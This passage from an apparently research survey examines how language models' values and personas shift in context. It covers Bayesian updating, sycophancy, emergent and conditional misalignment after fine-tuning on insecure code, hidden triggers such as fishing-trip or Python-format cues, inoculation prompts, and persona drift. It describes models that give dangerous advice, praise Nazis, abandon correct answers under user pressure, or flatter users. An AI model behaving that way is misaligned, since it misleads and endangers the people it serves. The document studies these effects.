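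In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) changed the position numbers that Qwen2.5-7B receives with its tokens, so that every example seemed to start at the same place. On a coin-flip task, where order is arbitrary, this cut the effect of order about 21-fold and barely raised the model's loss. On a task in which the first example had a special meaning, it raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. The model relies on position in both cases, so removing all order effects would also worsen its predictions on text in which order matters.

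They also measure how much arbitrary order costs. Let $b$ be the correct Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its predictions over all the orders. Then

$$\text{average over } g \text{ of } \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

The left side is the expected extra loss from reading the examples in one arbitrary order, and $J$ is the part of that loss that comes from order alone. After 256 coin flips, the total extra loss was only 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7B model and 0.011 for a 14B model. On a general knowledge test with eight worked examples in the prompt, the 7B model's probability for the right answer varied with the order of the examples, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. So a model can fail an exact test of exchangeability and still predict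 almost as well as a Bayesian. The explanation of value shifts needs this sort of approximate match, although nobody can calculate $b$ for a conversation.

One requirement survives even when order matters. Let $z$ be a persona that stays fixed through the conversation, $c$ the context so far, and $y$ a reply that the model samples from its own predictions. Coherent beliefs about the persona satisfy

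$$\sum_y p(y \mid c)\, p(z \mid c, y) = p(z \mid c)$$

In the running example, one passage about the grandfather raised the probability of a character like him to 17%, and the model then insisted on keeping the promise 32% of the time. If it insists, reading its own reply raises the character's probability to 48%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 2%. Weighted by how often each reply occurs, the average is still 17%. A reply can therefore shift the model's later answers a lot in either direction within a single conversation, but the model's replies alone shouldn't change its average answer over many conversations. Researchers could test this by branching one conversation many times and repeating the value question in each branch.

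### Training models to update better

Further training can bring models closer to Bayes' rule. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in repeated answers by training a model's early predictions to match its later ones. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, in which the model must infer what a person wants.

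Qiu and colleagues tested versions of Gemma 2 9B on a five-round flight recommendation task. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user prefers, from which it can infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. One version was trained on the user's true choices, and another on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, which makes mistakes while it is still learning about the user. The second version agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the first. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference for either version.

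Tsvilodub and colleagues then altered the models' activations to implant a belief about the user, and checked whether the recommendation changed when and only when it should. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 on this test and the other model scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The Bayesian-trained model also appears to gather evidence from all the rounds at once. When the researchers left open only the attention paths needed for this, its agreement with the Bayesian fell from 84% to 68%. When they left open only the paths for updating round by round, agreement fell to 56%.

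This experiment is closer to persona inference than coin flips are, because a user's preferences are a hidden property of a person. It also compares behaviour with a known posterior. However, the original model did little better than choosing flights at random, so it had to be trained to make this inference. Inferring personas may be easier, because pretraining text has many examples of people whose views go together and far fewer tables of flight choices.

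### Rival accounts of the mechanism

Bayes' rule specifies what a learner should predict, but a model could reach similar predictions in several ways. One is to imitate gradient descent, as small transformers appeared to do on linear rules. Suppose the context contains inputs $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, and the model predicts with a linear rule $w \cdot x$. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, gives a new input $x$ the prediction

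$$\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

This adds up the earlier answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new input. A simplified attention layer can calculate this sum, so each layer of a transformer could perform one step.

On this account, the more text resembles the question, the more it should change the answer. A story about a hardware shop should have little effect on an answer about foreign aid, whereas under persona inference it could affect answers on any subject where people like the grandfather have typical views. This difference disappears if the model's measure of similarity includes who is speaking. An S-curve does not favour either account, because if the sum above is a log odds, each example adds to it, just as evidence does under Bayes' rule.

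Another account attributes the value shifts to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If this copying caused the shifts, they should be narrow. A context full of "No" answers would make another "No" more probable, but the effect should shrink when the question needs a differently worded answer, and a story with no answers in it should have very little effect.

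Pure copying does poorly in short contexts because it assigns no probability to anything that hasn't yet appeared. Chlon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a Bayesian predictor and with one that uses only the frequencies so far. After four symbols from a four-symbol alphabet, the model's predictions, averaged over orders, were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian predictor's than to the frequency predictor's. By 256 symbols there was almost no difference, because the two methods converge. This experiment doesn't rule out copying combined with knowledge in the model's weights, which models can also do.

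A mixture of strategies is probably closest to the truth. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found signs of both copying and inference in Llama-3.1-8B. If value shifts come from a mixture of copying and persona inference, part of the shift should disappear when someone rewords the question, and another part should spread to new subjects. This account is also the hardest to test, because it can fit almost any curve if the weight on each strategy is freely adjustable. Wurgaft and colleagues could constrain the weights in their mixture of memorising and generalising, but only because they had designed the tasks.

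## Telling persona inference apart from other explanations

Persona inference is one way to explain why a chat model might give a stricter answer about promises after reading about someone's grandfather. At least five other explanations could account for the same change, and none of them needs the model to infer which character is answering:

- The model follows a request to play a role. A user might write "answer as my grandfather would". Even without that, the model could take the remark that it talks like him as a hint to keep doing so.
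- The model agrees with the user. Someone who admires a man for never going back on a handshake would probably like to hear that promises must be kept.
- An argument or new information moves the model. If the user adds that customers gave the grandfather credit because he kept his word, that is a reason for keeping promises.
- The model copies nearby wording. The phrase "never went back on one" makes similar phrases more probable in the reply.
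- The model has no settled value. The question is a close call, and a paragraph about the weather might have tipped it too.

The mixture formula also covers requests to play a role, because such a request gives the model very strong evidence about the persona. So a shift that follows a request does little to show that the model can infer a persona from weaker evidence.

### Agreement with the user

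Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. Researchers usually attribute it to training, since people give higher ratings to replies that affirm their views. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this account on two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, and varied who made the claim.

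Models followed the user's unsupported claim more often than a neutral third party's. But they followed the same claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

Shapira and colleagues also told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both cases, which is hard to explain if the model is seeking approval. They conclude that models treat the user's word as evidence and give it too much weight.

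Agreeing with the user and updating on information may be largely the same process. To test this, Shapira and colleagues found a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 shows a similar trade-off without this intervention. It adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed credible sources less often (27% compared with 98%).

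This behaviour looks roughly Bayesian, but the model is inferring the right answer rather than the speaker's character. The questions were factual, though, and models may treat values differently.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied agreement on political values by giving 13 models news items based on 450 policy dilemmas. Some prompts described the user's political group, and others included the user's opinion but not their identity. Three judge models scored each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

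Describing the user's group was enough to move all 13 models towards that group's usual position. Models that responded strongly to the description tended to respond weakly to stated opinions (a correlation of −0.76). Kimi K2.5 was an extreme case. When a user from a committed conservative group expressed a left-leaning opinion, its reply moved 6.9 points to the right. Simply agreeing with the user would have moved the reply left, so Kimi seems to have relied on a stereotype of the user instead of what the user said.

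Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own in the system prompt. If the user's politics change a model's answers by changing which persona it infers, they should matter less once the system prompt has settled the model's persona, because a posterior near 0 or 1 hardly moves. But the assigned persona changed only where the model started, not how far the user could move it. Whether a model had an assigned persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of its shifts.

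This is fairly good evidence that the user's politics affect the reply mainly through something other than persona inference, such as the model tailoring its reply to the reader. It isn't conclusive, since the models may have only partly adopted their assigned personas.

### Answers that depend on the phrasing

Unstable answers are a problem for any theory of value shifts because they can look like shifts even when the model's values haven't changed. *Beyond Sycophancy* tests for this instability directly by rewording a sample of moral dilemmas in two ways, without changing their meaning, and asking for an answer on a seven-point scale. Depending on the model, the most probable answer was the same for the original and both rewordings in only 50% to 75% of dilemmas.

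However, the dilemmas stayed in nearly the same order from one end of the scale to the other, with correlations of at least 0.87. The models evidently had positions on these dilemmas but expressed them imprecisely. This instability could explain small changes, but it does not explain large changes in the same direction well.

Survey questions have the same weakness. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) gave models World Values Survey questions in three languages. How similar the models' values appeared to those of people in five countries depended significantly on whether a model reasoned before answering and whether the software sampled its answer or took the most probable one.

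Libovický also compared how answers to different questions correlate. A model can closely match people on each question without its answers correlating the way people's do. This is some evidence against persona inference, which requires values to come in clusters, although a model's default answers need not show every cluster it has learned.

Sensitivity to phrasing may not be entirely noise. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) points out that when a question has no fixed answer, a model may use the wording or the order of the options as evidence about how to respond. A useful test is to add irrelevant text, such as a paragraph about the weather. If the model has no settled value, this text should change its answers about as often as a paragraph about a strict grandfather would, and in no consistent direction.

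### Two predictions that set persona inference apart

Persona inference predicts that a shift in one trait should bring along other traits that usually accompany it, even if the text never mentions them. Suppose again that there are two personas, and that the other persona's posterior probability rises by $\Delta\pi$. Let the default persona give a certain answer to question A with probability $a_0$ and the other persona with probability $a_1$, and write $b_0$ and $b_1$ for the same probabilities on question B. The model's answers then change by

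$$\Delta a = (a_1 - a_0)\,\Delta\pi, \qquad \Delta b = (b_1 - b_0)\,\Delta\pi$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\Delta b}{\Delta a} = \frac{b_1 - b_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

The posterior has dropped out, so the two shifts should keep the same ratio however strong the evidence is and whatever text provided it.

In the running example, the default persona insists on keeping the promise 20% of the time and the grandfather 90%. Suppose the default persona would lend money to a neighbour without a written contract 30% of the time and the grandfather 65%. The personas differ by 70 points on the promise and 35 on the loan, so the answer about lending should always move half as far. When the grandfather's posterior is 17%, the model insists on the promise 32% of the time and would lend the money 36% of the time. At 80%, the figures are 76% and 58%.

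With more than two personas, the ratio can vary, because a strict grandfather and a strict judge may agree about promises but not about contracts. Researchers could also invent a persona afterwards to fit whichever answers happened to move together. To avoid this, they would have to decide which values go together before running the experiment, for example by using surveys of people.

The other prediction is that the same words should matter less when the context explains them without reference to the speaker's character, as with the extremist passage that a user asks the model to quote. If $e$ is the text and $r$ is the situation that prompted it, the evidence about the persona is the ratio

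$$\frac{P(e \mid z_1, r)}{P(e \mid z_0, r)}$$

If nobody asked for a security hole, a malicious programmer might be 50 times as likely as an honest one to write code with one. If a teacher asked for flawed code to show a class, the two would be about equally likely to write it. A model that merely copied what it had seen would be affected equally in both cases.

### Broad changes from narrow training

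The best-known evidence for both predictions comes from training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice, to about 20% of a set of open questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

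Marks and colleagues explain such results by asking what sort of character would have written the training reply. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on that code makes a malicious Assistant more probable. They also cite a harmless example, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names later said that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. This example is useful because damage to the model's safety training can't explain it.

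*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect also occurs in models that never had safety training. A small amount of further training on harmless examples reversed it, even when the examples were unrelated to alignment. So the narrow training probably hadn't destroyed the model's ability to behave well.

A pattern similar to the fixed ratio between shifts also appears in fine-tuned models. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often these models showed a persona, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic", in the domain they were trained on and in other domains. After a standard transformation, the two rates often had a nearly linear relationship across different models and training methods.

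*Steering Geometry* (2026) found more mixed results for values. It steered models towards one value and checked whether related values moved as a psychological theory of human values predicts. The related values did so with some steering methods but moved unpredictably with others, even though the target value changed by a similar amount.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions. This is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because the assistant's words were unchanged and only the user's reason for asking differed.

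Emergent misalignment is not universal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempted replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mainly the largest. Another study found misaligned answers in well under 1% of cases. There, even models trained on code requested for teaching were significantly more misaligned than the original model, so an innocent reason for the request may weaken the effect without removing it.

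### Inoculation prompts and hidden triggers

Inoculation prompting uses the innocent explanation as a training method. During training, developers add a prompt that makes the bad behaviour unsurprising, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and they remove it afterwards. The model then behaves normally by default, but it has still learned the behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that telling such a model "You are evil" easily brings the misalignment back, and that "You write insecure code" also does so to some degree.

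Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless cues can also trigger misaligned answers. In what they call conditional misalignment, a model looks fine on standard tests but gives misaligned answers when the prompt resembles its training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string.

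In another experiment, a model was trained on recipes that contained poison only if they also contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

The misbehaviour goes well beyond what the models were trained to do. A Python format can bring out harmful advice and extreme political views on subjects unrelated to programming, as we should expect if the cue selects a whole character. The cues that trigger the misbehaviour fit persona inference less well. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In later tests, some of these models also claimed to be Hitler when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".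 A reader who understood that instruction would take it as evidence against an unexpected character, so the models seem to have responded to the words the two prompts share.

The teaching explanation was also less protective than it first appeared. GPT-4.1 models trained on code requested for teaching behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. If the explanation had fully accounted for the code, mentioning a class should have been harmless.

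Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training both changes the model's overall tendencies and ties some behaviour to particular cues. An innocent explanation reduces the first effect but may not remove the second. Persona inference therefore explains well how widely the behaviour spreads, while learned associations with wording better explain what triggers it.

### The persona hierarchy model

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict how widely a trained behaviour will spread. It proposes that the default persona is a shared layer beneath the more specific personas that prompts bring out. If so, training that changes the shared layer should affect all personas, while training that changes a specific persona should mostly affect that one.

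They fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours included mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's activations from their default. The further a prompt moved them, the more closely the behaviour stayed tied to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

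An intervention by Zhao and colleagues supports a causal reading. They first trained the model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, then trained it to cheat under that prompt. Without the first step, the model cheated 18.5 percentage points more often under the training prompt than under other prompts. Adding the first step eliminated this difference.

The mixture formula treats personas as separate hypotheses with no shared layer, so changing how one behaves need not affect the rest. If the hierarchy is real, text in the context may only partly replace the default persona. In one test, a system prompt that told the untrained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests raised its acceptance rate from 0% to only 76%. This resembles the earlier suggestion that the Assistant's preferences influence everything the model writes.

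Zhao and colleagues varied only the system prompt. They say it remains open whether the relationship holds when the context comes from several turns of conversation, the user's framing or a document, as it does in most value shifts.

### From changed weights to changed context

Evidence from training only indirectly supports claims about persona inference in context. Training adjusts the weights to make certain replies more probable. It may do this by making a persona more probable, but it can also link a reply to a cue or change how the default persona behaves. When narrow training has broad effects, this shows that the traits are connected inside the model, but not that a model with frozen weights will infer one trait from another while reading.

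The amount of evidence also differs greatly. The fish experiment used 6,000 recipes, whereas a user's story might be three sentences long. This difference also matters when interpreting negative results, because an open model that doesn't become misaligned after training on insecure code might still infer a villainous persona from a well-written page.

Two findings connect the effects of training with those of context. Persona vectors respond to both, as described earlier, so the two share at least some mechanisms. *Story Imprinting* (2026), which trained models on stories, reports that the assistant absorbs traits from the characters it most resembles. The same happened in pretrained models where only sample conversations in the context had set up an assistant.

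Conditional misalignment is even closer to persona inference, because the cue is a few words of context and the weights don't change while the model reads it. It shows that a short text can switch on a broad set of traits. But the developers' training created the link between the cue and those traits, whereas in persona inference the link has to come from pretraining.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

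A better test would keep the words the same and change only whose words they are. The following design is a proposal. It starts with a short passage that expresses a value and includes a reason, such as "A promise that binds only when it's convenient is worthless, because nobody could rely on it." The passage appears in one of four ways:

- as the model's own words, in an earlier reply;
- as the user's view;
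- as a quotation from an unnamed book, in which the user wants to know how many commas there are;
- as an argument to consider, with no speaker given.

The model then answers a question about promises, questions about values that tend to go with strictness about promises, and questions about values that don't. Each question goes to a fresh copy of the conversation. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

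| Explanation | What moves the answer about promises | Related values | Unrelated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona inference | The model's own words most, the user's view less, the quotation hardly at all | Move in proportion to how closely they go with the first value | Stay the same |
| Role request | None of the four, unless the user adds a request | Move as the role implies | Move only if the role implies it |
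| Agreement with the user | The user's view | Move towards what this user probably thinks | Stay the same |
| Argument or information | The argument, and the other versions as far as the model considers the reason | Move only where the reason applies | Stay the same |
| Copying | All four about equally | Move only if the answer can reuse the words | Move only if the answer can reuse the words |
| No settled value | All four, and irrelevant text as well | Change in no consistent direction | Change in no consistent direction |

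Persona inference and agreement with the user both predict that related values will shift too. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a different person, with different views, ask the final questions. The model's answers should change to suit the new person if it was agreeing with the user, but the shift should remain if its persona had changed.

Another version would test the effect of giving the passage an innocent explanation. The passage again appears in the model's own reply, but only because the user asked for a line for a character in a play. Most of the shift should disappear if persona inference causes it, but remain if copying does.

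The prompts being compared need to match closely in wording. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) compares a claim from a verified source with one from the user, and controls separately for differences in wording and position between its two prompts. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models followed a wrong arithmetic answer more often when it appeared to come from a tool than from a user. But the user's wording had an even larger effect than the source, and models followed the user's answer more often when the user described running a calculation, which closed part of the gap with the tool.

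### What published tests have found so far

The closest published experiment is in *Beyond Sycophancy*. GPT-4o came to prefer a position it hadn't originally favoured in 91% of cases when told the position was its own previous answer, 44% when told it was the user's, and 17% when told it was another AI's. Persona inference predicts this order. Most of the advantage for the model's own answer came from the word "your".

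In the five newest models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between "your answer" and "another AI's answer" was much smaller, at 5 to 27 percentage points. Perhaps these models give little weight to a report of an earlier answer they can't see in the conversation. The proposed design avoids this problem by putting the words in the model's own turn.

A model that tends to stay consistent would produce the same order without inferring anything about character. Only questions about other values could distinguish these two explanations, but the experiment repeated the same dilemma each time.

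The speaker seems to matter much less for facts. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer and attributed it to a teammate, an unverified tool or no one. GPT-4o mini abandoned its correct answer in 27%, 25% and 28% of cases respectively, compared with 2% when it received no message. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) likewise found that models corrected every wrong answer in its matched comparisons, whether the prompt called it their own or another assistant's.

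On a political question, by contrast, the speaker can matter a great deal. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a test in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that such a person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. It was inferring views from identity, as persona inference requires, but the views were those of the supposed speaker rather than of a persona the model had adopted.

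### Which shifts fit which explanation

Persona inference fits best when the added text contains nothing about the question. The clearest case is the test by Lin and colleagues, in which attributing the answers to a careful professor made a model more truthful on questions the prompt didn't mention. New information and copying can't easily explain this result, though the test concerned facts rather than values.

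Grok 4's shift after reading conservative books also fits persona inference well, because it persisted when Geng and colleagues removed the 200 most relevant sentences. After reading progressive books, Grok 4 changed sides in 73% to 83% of cases with up to 100 sentences removed, but in 53% with 200 removed, so that shift probably depended more on specific information.

In Gemma, replaying a conversation changed the model's internal representations much more than a story did. These results also fit persona inference, but they fit a habit of consistency about equally well.

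Agreement with the user explains the shifts seen after a user identified as liberal or conservative at least as well as persona inference does, and Fu and colleagues' role-play results make it the better explanation. The same applies to the grandfather story, since a user who tells it has made clear which answer they want.

Debate and persuasion supply arguments as well as pressure, so GPT-5's large shifts could have occurred without a change of persona. The clauses that Sauter and Schirmer added to moral dilemmas and politically loaded terms both carry information, which could also change a model's answers without changing its persona. The multiple-choice format probably produced some of the loaded terms' effect on GPT-6 Luna.

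Unsettled values best explain the changes that had no clear direction, such as those in Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions and in Grok 4's answers after it read Marx.

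## How long a shift lasts and whether it can be undone

A chat model's weights stay the same during a conversation, so a value shift that comes from persona inference can last only as long as something in the context supports the new persona. Bayes' rule predicts fairly exactly what would end such a shift. Several experiments are relevant to these predictions, though they mostly involve facts, speaking styles and names rather than values.

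### Predictions from adding log odds

The predictions in this part are derivations from the log-odds formula, not experimental results.

A new conversation starts with an empty context, so the log odds return to the prior. In the running example, the probability of the grandfather-like character falls from 80% to 1%, however long the earlier conversation was. Evidence carries over only if the product saves notes about its users and adds them to later contexts. If a saved note about the grandfather is as strong evidence as one of the two original passages, the probability starts at 17% in the next conversation.

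To undo a shift within a conversation, new text has to lower the log odds by as much as the earlier text raised them. Two passages raised the log odds of the character over the default assistant from −4.60 to +1.40. Text that lowered them by 1.40 would make the two equally probable again, but returning to the prior would take a reduction of 6.00. Text that is equally probable from both should change nothing, however much of it the user adds.

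A retraction could work faster. If the user admits to making up the grandfather, an ideal reader would stop treating the two passages as evidence, and the whole 6.00 would disappear at once. But any replies the model has already given in the grandfather's manner would remain in the context, and they are evidence too.

These figures assume that every item counts equally. In the equation that Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted, the $n$th example counts in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, so later ones count for less. If contrary examples simply continue the count, undoing $N$ examples takes $M$ contrary ones, where

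$$(N+M)^{1-\alpha} - N^{1-\alpha} = N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M = \left(2^{1/(1-\alpha)} - 1\right) N$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $M$ is $3N$, so undoing a shift caused by 20 examples takes 60 contrary ones. But if later examples count for less only because they repeat earlier ones, contrary examples are new information and may start at full weight, in which case 20 would be enough.

Recent text might instead count for more. Suppose each new item multiplies the weight of everything before it by $\lambda$. If $b$ is the prior log odds and $e_t$ is the evidence in item $t$, then

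$$\ell_{t} = b + \lambda\,(\ell_{t-1} - b) + e_{t}$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives simple accumulation. With $\lambda = 0.9$, six contrary items are enough to undo 20 equally strong earlier ones. Forgetting also limits the size of the shift, because items that each add $e$ can never add more than $e/(1-\lambda)$ in total. Under simple accumulation, 26 weak sentences with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 made the grandfather the more probable speaker, but with $\lambda = 0.9$ no number of them could raise his probability above 6%.

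Neutral text is the best way to tell these possibilities apart. If evidence simply accumulates, neutral text should leave a shift unchanged, but with $\lambda = 0.9$, only 12% of a shift in log odds would remain after 20 neutral items.

### Retracting, outweighing and deleting

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested several ways of undoing a shift in factual answers. In each conversation, a user recommends a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, more insistently with each turn, and then withdraws the pressure in one of these ways. Shnaidman ran each of seven open-weight models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks, and compared the probability of the wrong answer after each attempted repair with its probability in a conversation without pressure.

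| Attempted repair | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| The user admits the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system instruction warns about the pressure | 2 |
| The model checks its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the factual task replaces it | 12 |
| Deletion of the whole history | 14 |

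The perfect score for deletion is almost guaranteed, because the model then reads nearly the same text it would have read without the pressure. The results for summaries are more informative. They suggest that saved memory need not preserve a shift if it leaves out the user's advocacy.

Retraction worked much less well than it would with an ideal reader. A request to ignore the pressure often helped a little, and the criteria for full restoration were strict, but models still gave the user's wrong answer 41.2% of the time after such a request. One possible reason is that the model's own wrong answers also stayed in the context. Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from a model's tendency to stay consistent with itself. The same problem would arise if someone took back the story about the grandfather after the model had already given his answer.

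Other results fit simple accumulation quite well. In five of the worst-affected combinations, the wrong answer was 46 percentage points more probable than it should have been. Removing the most insistent turn cut this excess to 41 points, removing the two most insistent kinds of turn cut it to 28, and removing all the pressure eliminated it. Strong contrary evidence also improved the answers, even with the whole history still in place. When Shnaidman added trusted information about the right answer, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. This was an easy test, though, because the model could copy the answer from the added text, and no such reference text exists for a question about promises.

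### A model that reads its own replies

A Bayesian model's replies join its context, but on average they don't change a persona's probability (the martingale property), so a shift doesn't necessarily reinforce itself. Suppose persona A starts at 10% and persona B at 90%, and A answers yes to a certain kind of question 90% of the time, while B does so 20% of the time. The model says yes 27% of the time, which raises A to 33%, and no 73% of the time, which lowers A to 1.4%, so the average stays at 10%.

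Each conversation still settles on one persona. With a series of different questions, every yes adds 1.50 to A's log odds and every no subtracts 2.08. A starts at 10%, and 10% of conversations settle on it, while the other 90% settle on B. In the conversations that settle on A, its probability typically rises above 95% after about five replies. If a user's story raises A to 33% at the start, a third of conversations will settle on A instead of a tenth. The effect of a brief nudge can therefore last in some conversations and disappear in others.

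A conversation that settles on A looks like a runaway process when viewed on its own. The drift is real only if the average over many conversations moves steadily in one direction. In that case, either the user's messages are supplying evidence or the model isn't updating coherently.

The result also depends on sampling. If the software always picks the most probable answer, the model in the example says no every time, despite the 27% probability of a yes, and A's probability shrinks towards zero. This setting tends to entrench whichever persona is already most probable.

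### The Waluigi argument

In a forum post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo (2023) argued that models collapse into bad personas and don't come back. In the post's main example, a prompt describes a chatbot called Bob as hating croissants. Bob might really hate them, or he might secretly love them and be hiding it from a tyrannical regime.

A pretender can say anything a sincere croissant-hater would say, so no reply rules him out. But if Bob declares his love of croissants, the sincere version is no longer plausible. Each reply has some chance of containing such a declaration, so if the conversation goes on long enough, Bob should become the pretender and stay that way. As evidence, Nardo cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned rude in several published conversations and didn't become polite again in any of them.

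A reader's comment under the post gives a counterexample. Suppose the sincere character always outputs "A", the pretender outputs "A" or "B" with equal probability, and each starts at 50%. Every "A" doubles the odds that the character is sincere, so after ten of them the odds are 1,024 to 1. The chance of ever seeing a "B" approaches 50% as the conversation gets longer but never exceeds it. The original argument leaves out the evidence of sincerity that each reply without a slip provides. A "B" rules out the sincere character at once, while each "A" makes it only somewhat more likely, but the two effects balance exactly on average, as a yes and a no did for persona A.

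Nardo accepted that this was probably right about the mathematics, but suggested that the remaining pretenders might slip only when they hear a particular phrase. Good behaviour before that would be no evidence that they were absent. But collapse would depend on whether the user says the phrase rather than on how long the conversation lasts.

The argument is easier to defend if the model has limited memory. If the context holds only the last ten replies, the pretender's probability can't fall below 1 in 1,025. If he also keeps saying "B" forever once he has said it, collapse is eventually certain, but in the toy example it would take about 2,000 replies on average. A context that holds 30 replies raises this to about two billion, and current contexts can hold far more. Nardo later wrote that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable", since a model with limited memory could also get stuck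 in other ways, such as repeating one word.

One conversation in *The Assistant Axis* shows a model recovering. The first message told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and the model began giving unethical advice. The user then asked some ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's activations gradually moved back into the normal range for the Assistant. When the user asked how to get a fake passport, the model refused in half of the reruns, although it had complied with every earlier harmful request. This is a single case, but it shows that a shift isn't always permanent.

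### Drift away from the default persona

In the same paper, Lu and colleagues looked for drift when nobody was trying to change the persona. They had three frontier models play users in conversations with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They compared four kinds of conversation: help with coding, help with writing, therapy-like talks about emotional problems, and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they invented five users with 20 topics each and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns.

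The models drifted only slightly in coding and writing conversations, staying within the Assistant's usual range on the Assistant Axis, but moved well away from that range in therapy and philosophy conversations. All three models showed this pattern, whichever frontier model played the user. In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen hedged at first but ended up calling the user, whose relatives were worried, a pioneer of a new kind of mind.

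This average drift is compatible with Bayesian updating, because the users' messages keep supplying evidence. The largest departures from the Assistant came after messages in which users pressed the model to describe its inner experience or disclosed emotional distress. Technical questions, editing requests and how-to questions kept the model close to the Assistant. People presumably confide in a friend more often than in a software assistant, so a confession is some evidence that a friend is answering.

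To find out what drives the movement, Lu and colleagues converted each of about 15,000 user messages into a list of numbers that captures its meaning. They used these lists to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis and how far that was from its previous reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in movement. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, rather than on where the model was before.

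If that is right, it counts against the idea that evidence simply accumulates. If it did, each message should predict the change in position well, while the position itself should depend on the whole conversation so far. A strong bias towards recent text would produce the observed pattern.

But the analysis doesn't really compare the two predictors. Someone who writes like a therapy patient in turn 10 probably wrote that way in turns 1 to 9, so the latest message also reveals what the earlier ones were like. It could predict the position well even if all the messages counted equally. Lu and colleagues did not report how well the previous position predicts the current one, which would be the obvious comparison. A better experiment would put the same final message after a therapy conversation and after a coding conversation, and check whether the replies differ.

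### Conversations between models

When two models talk to each other, no human supplies new evidence. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They represented the content and style of each reply as numbers and tracked how these changed.

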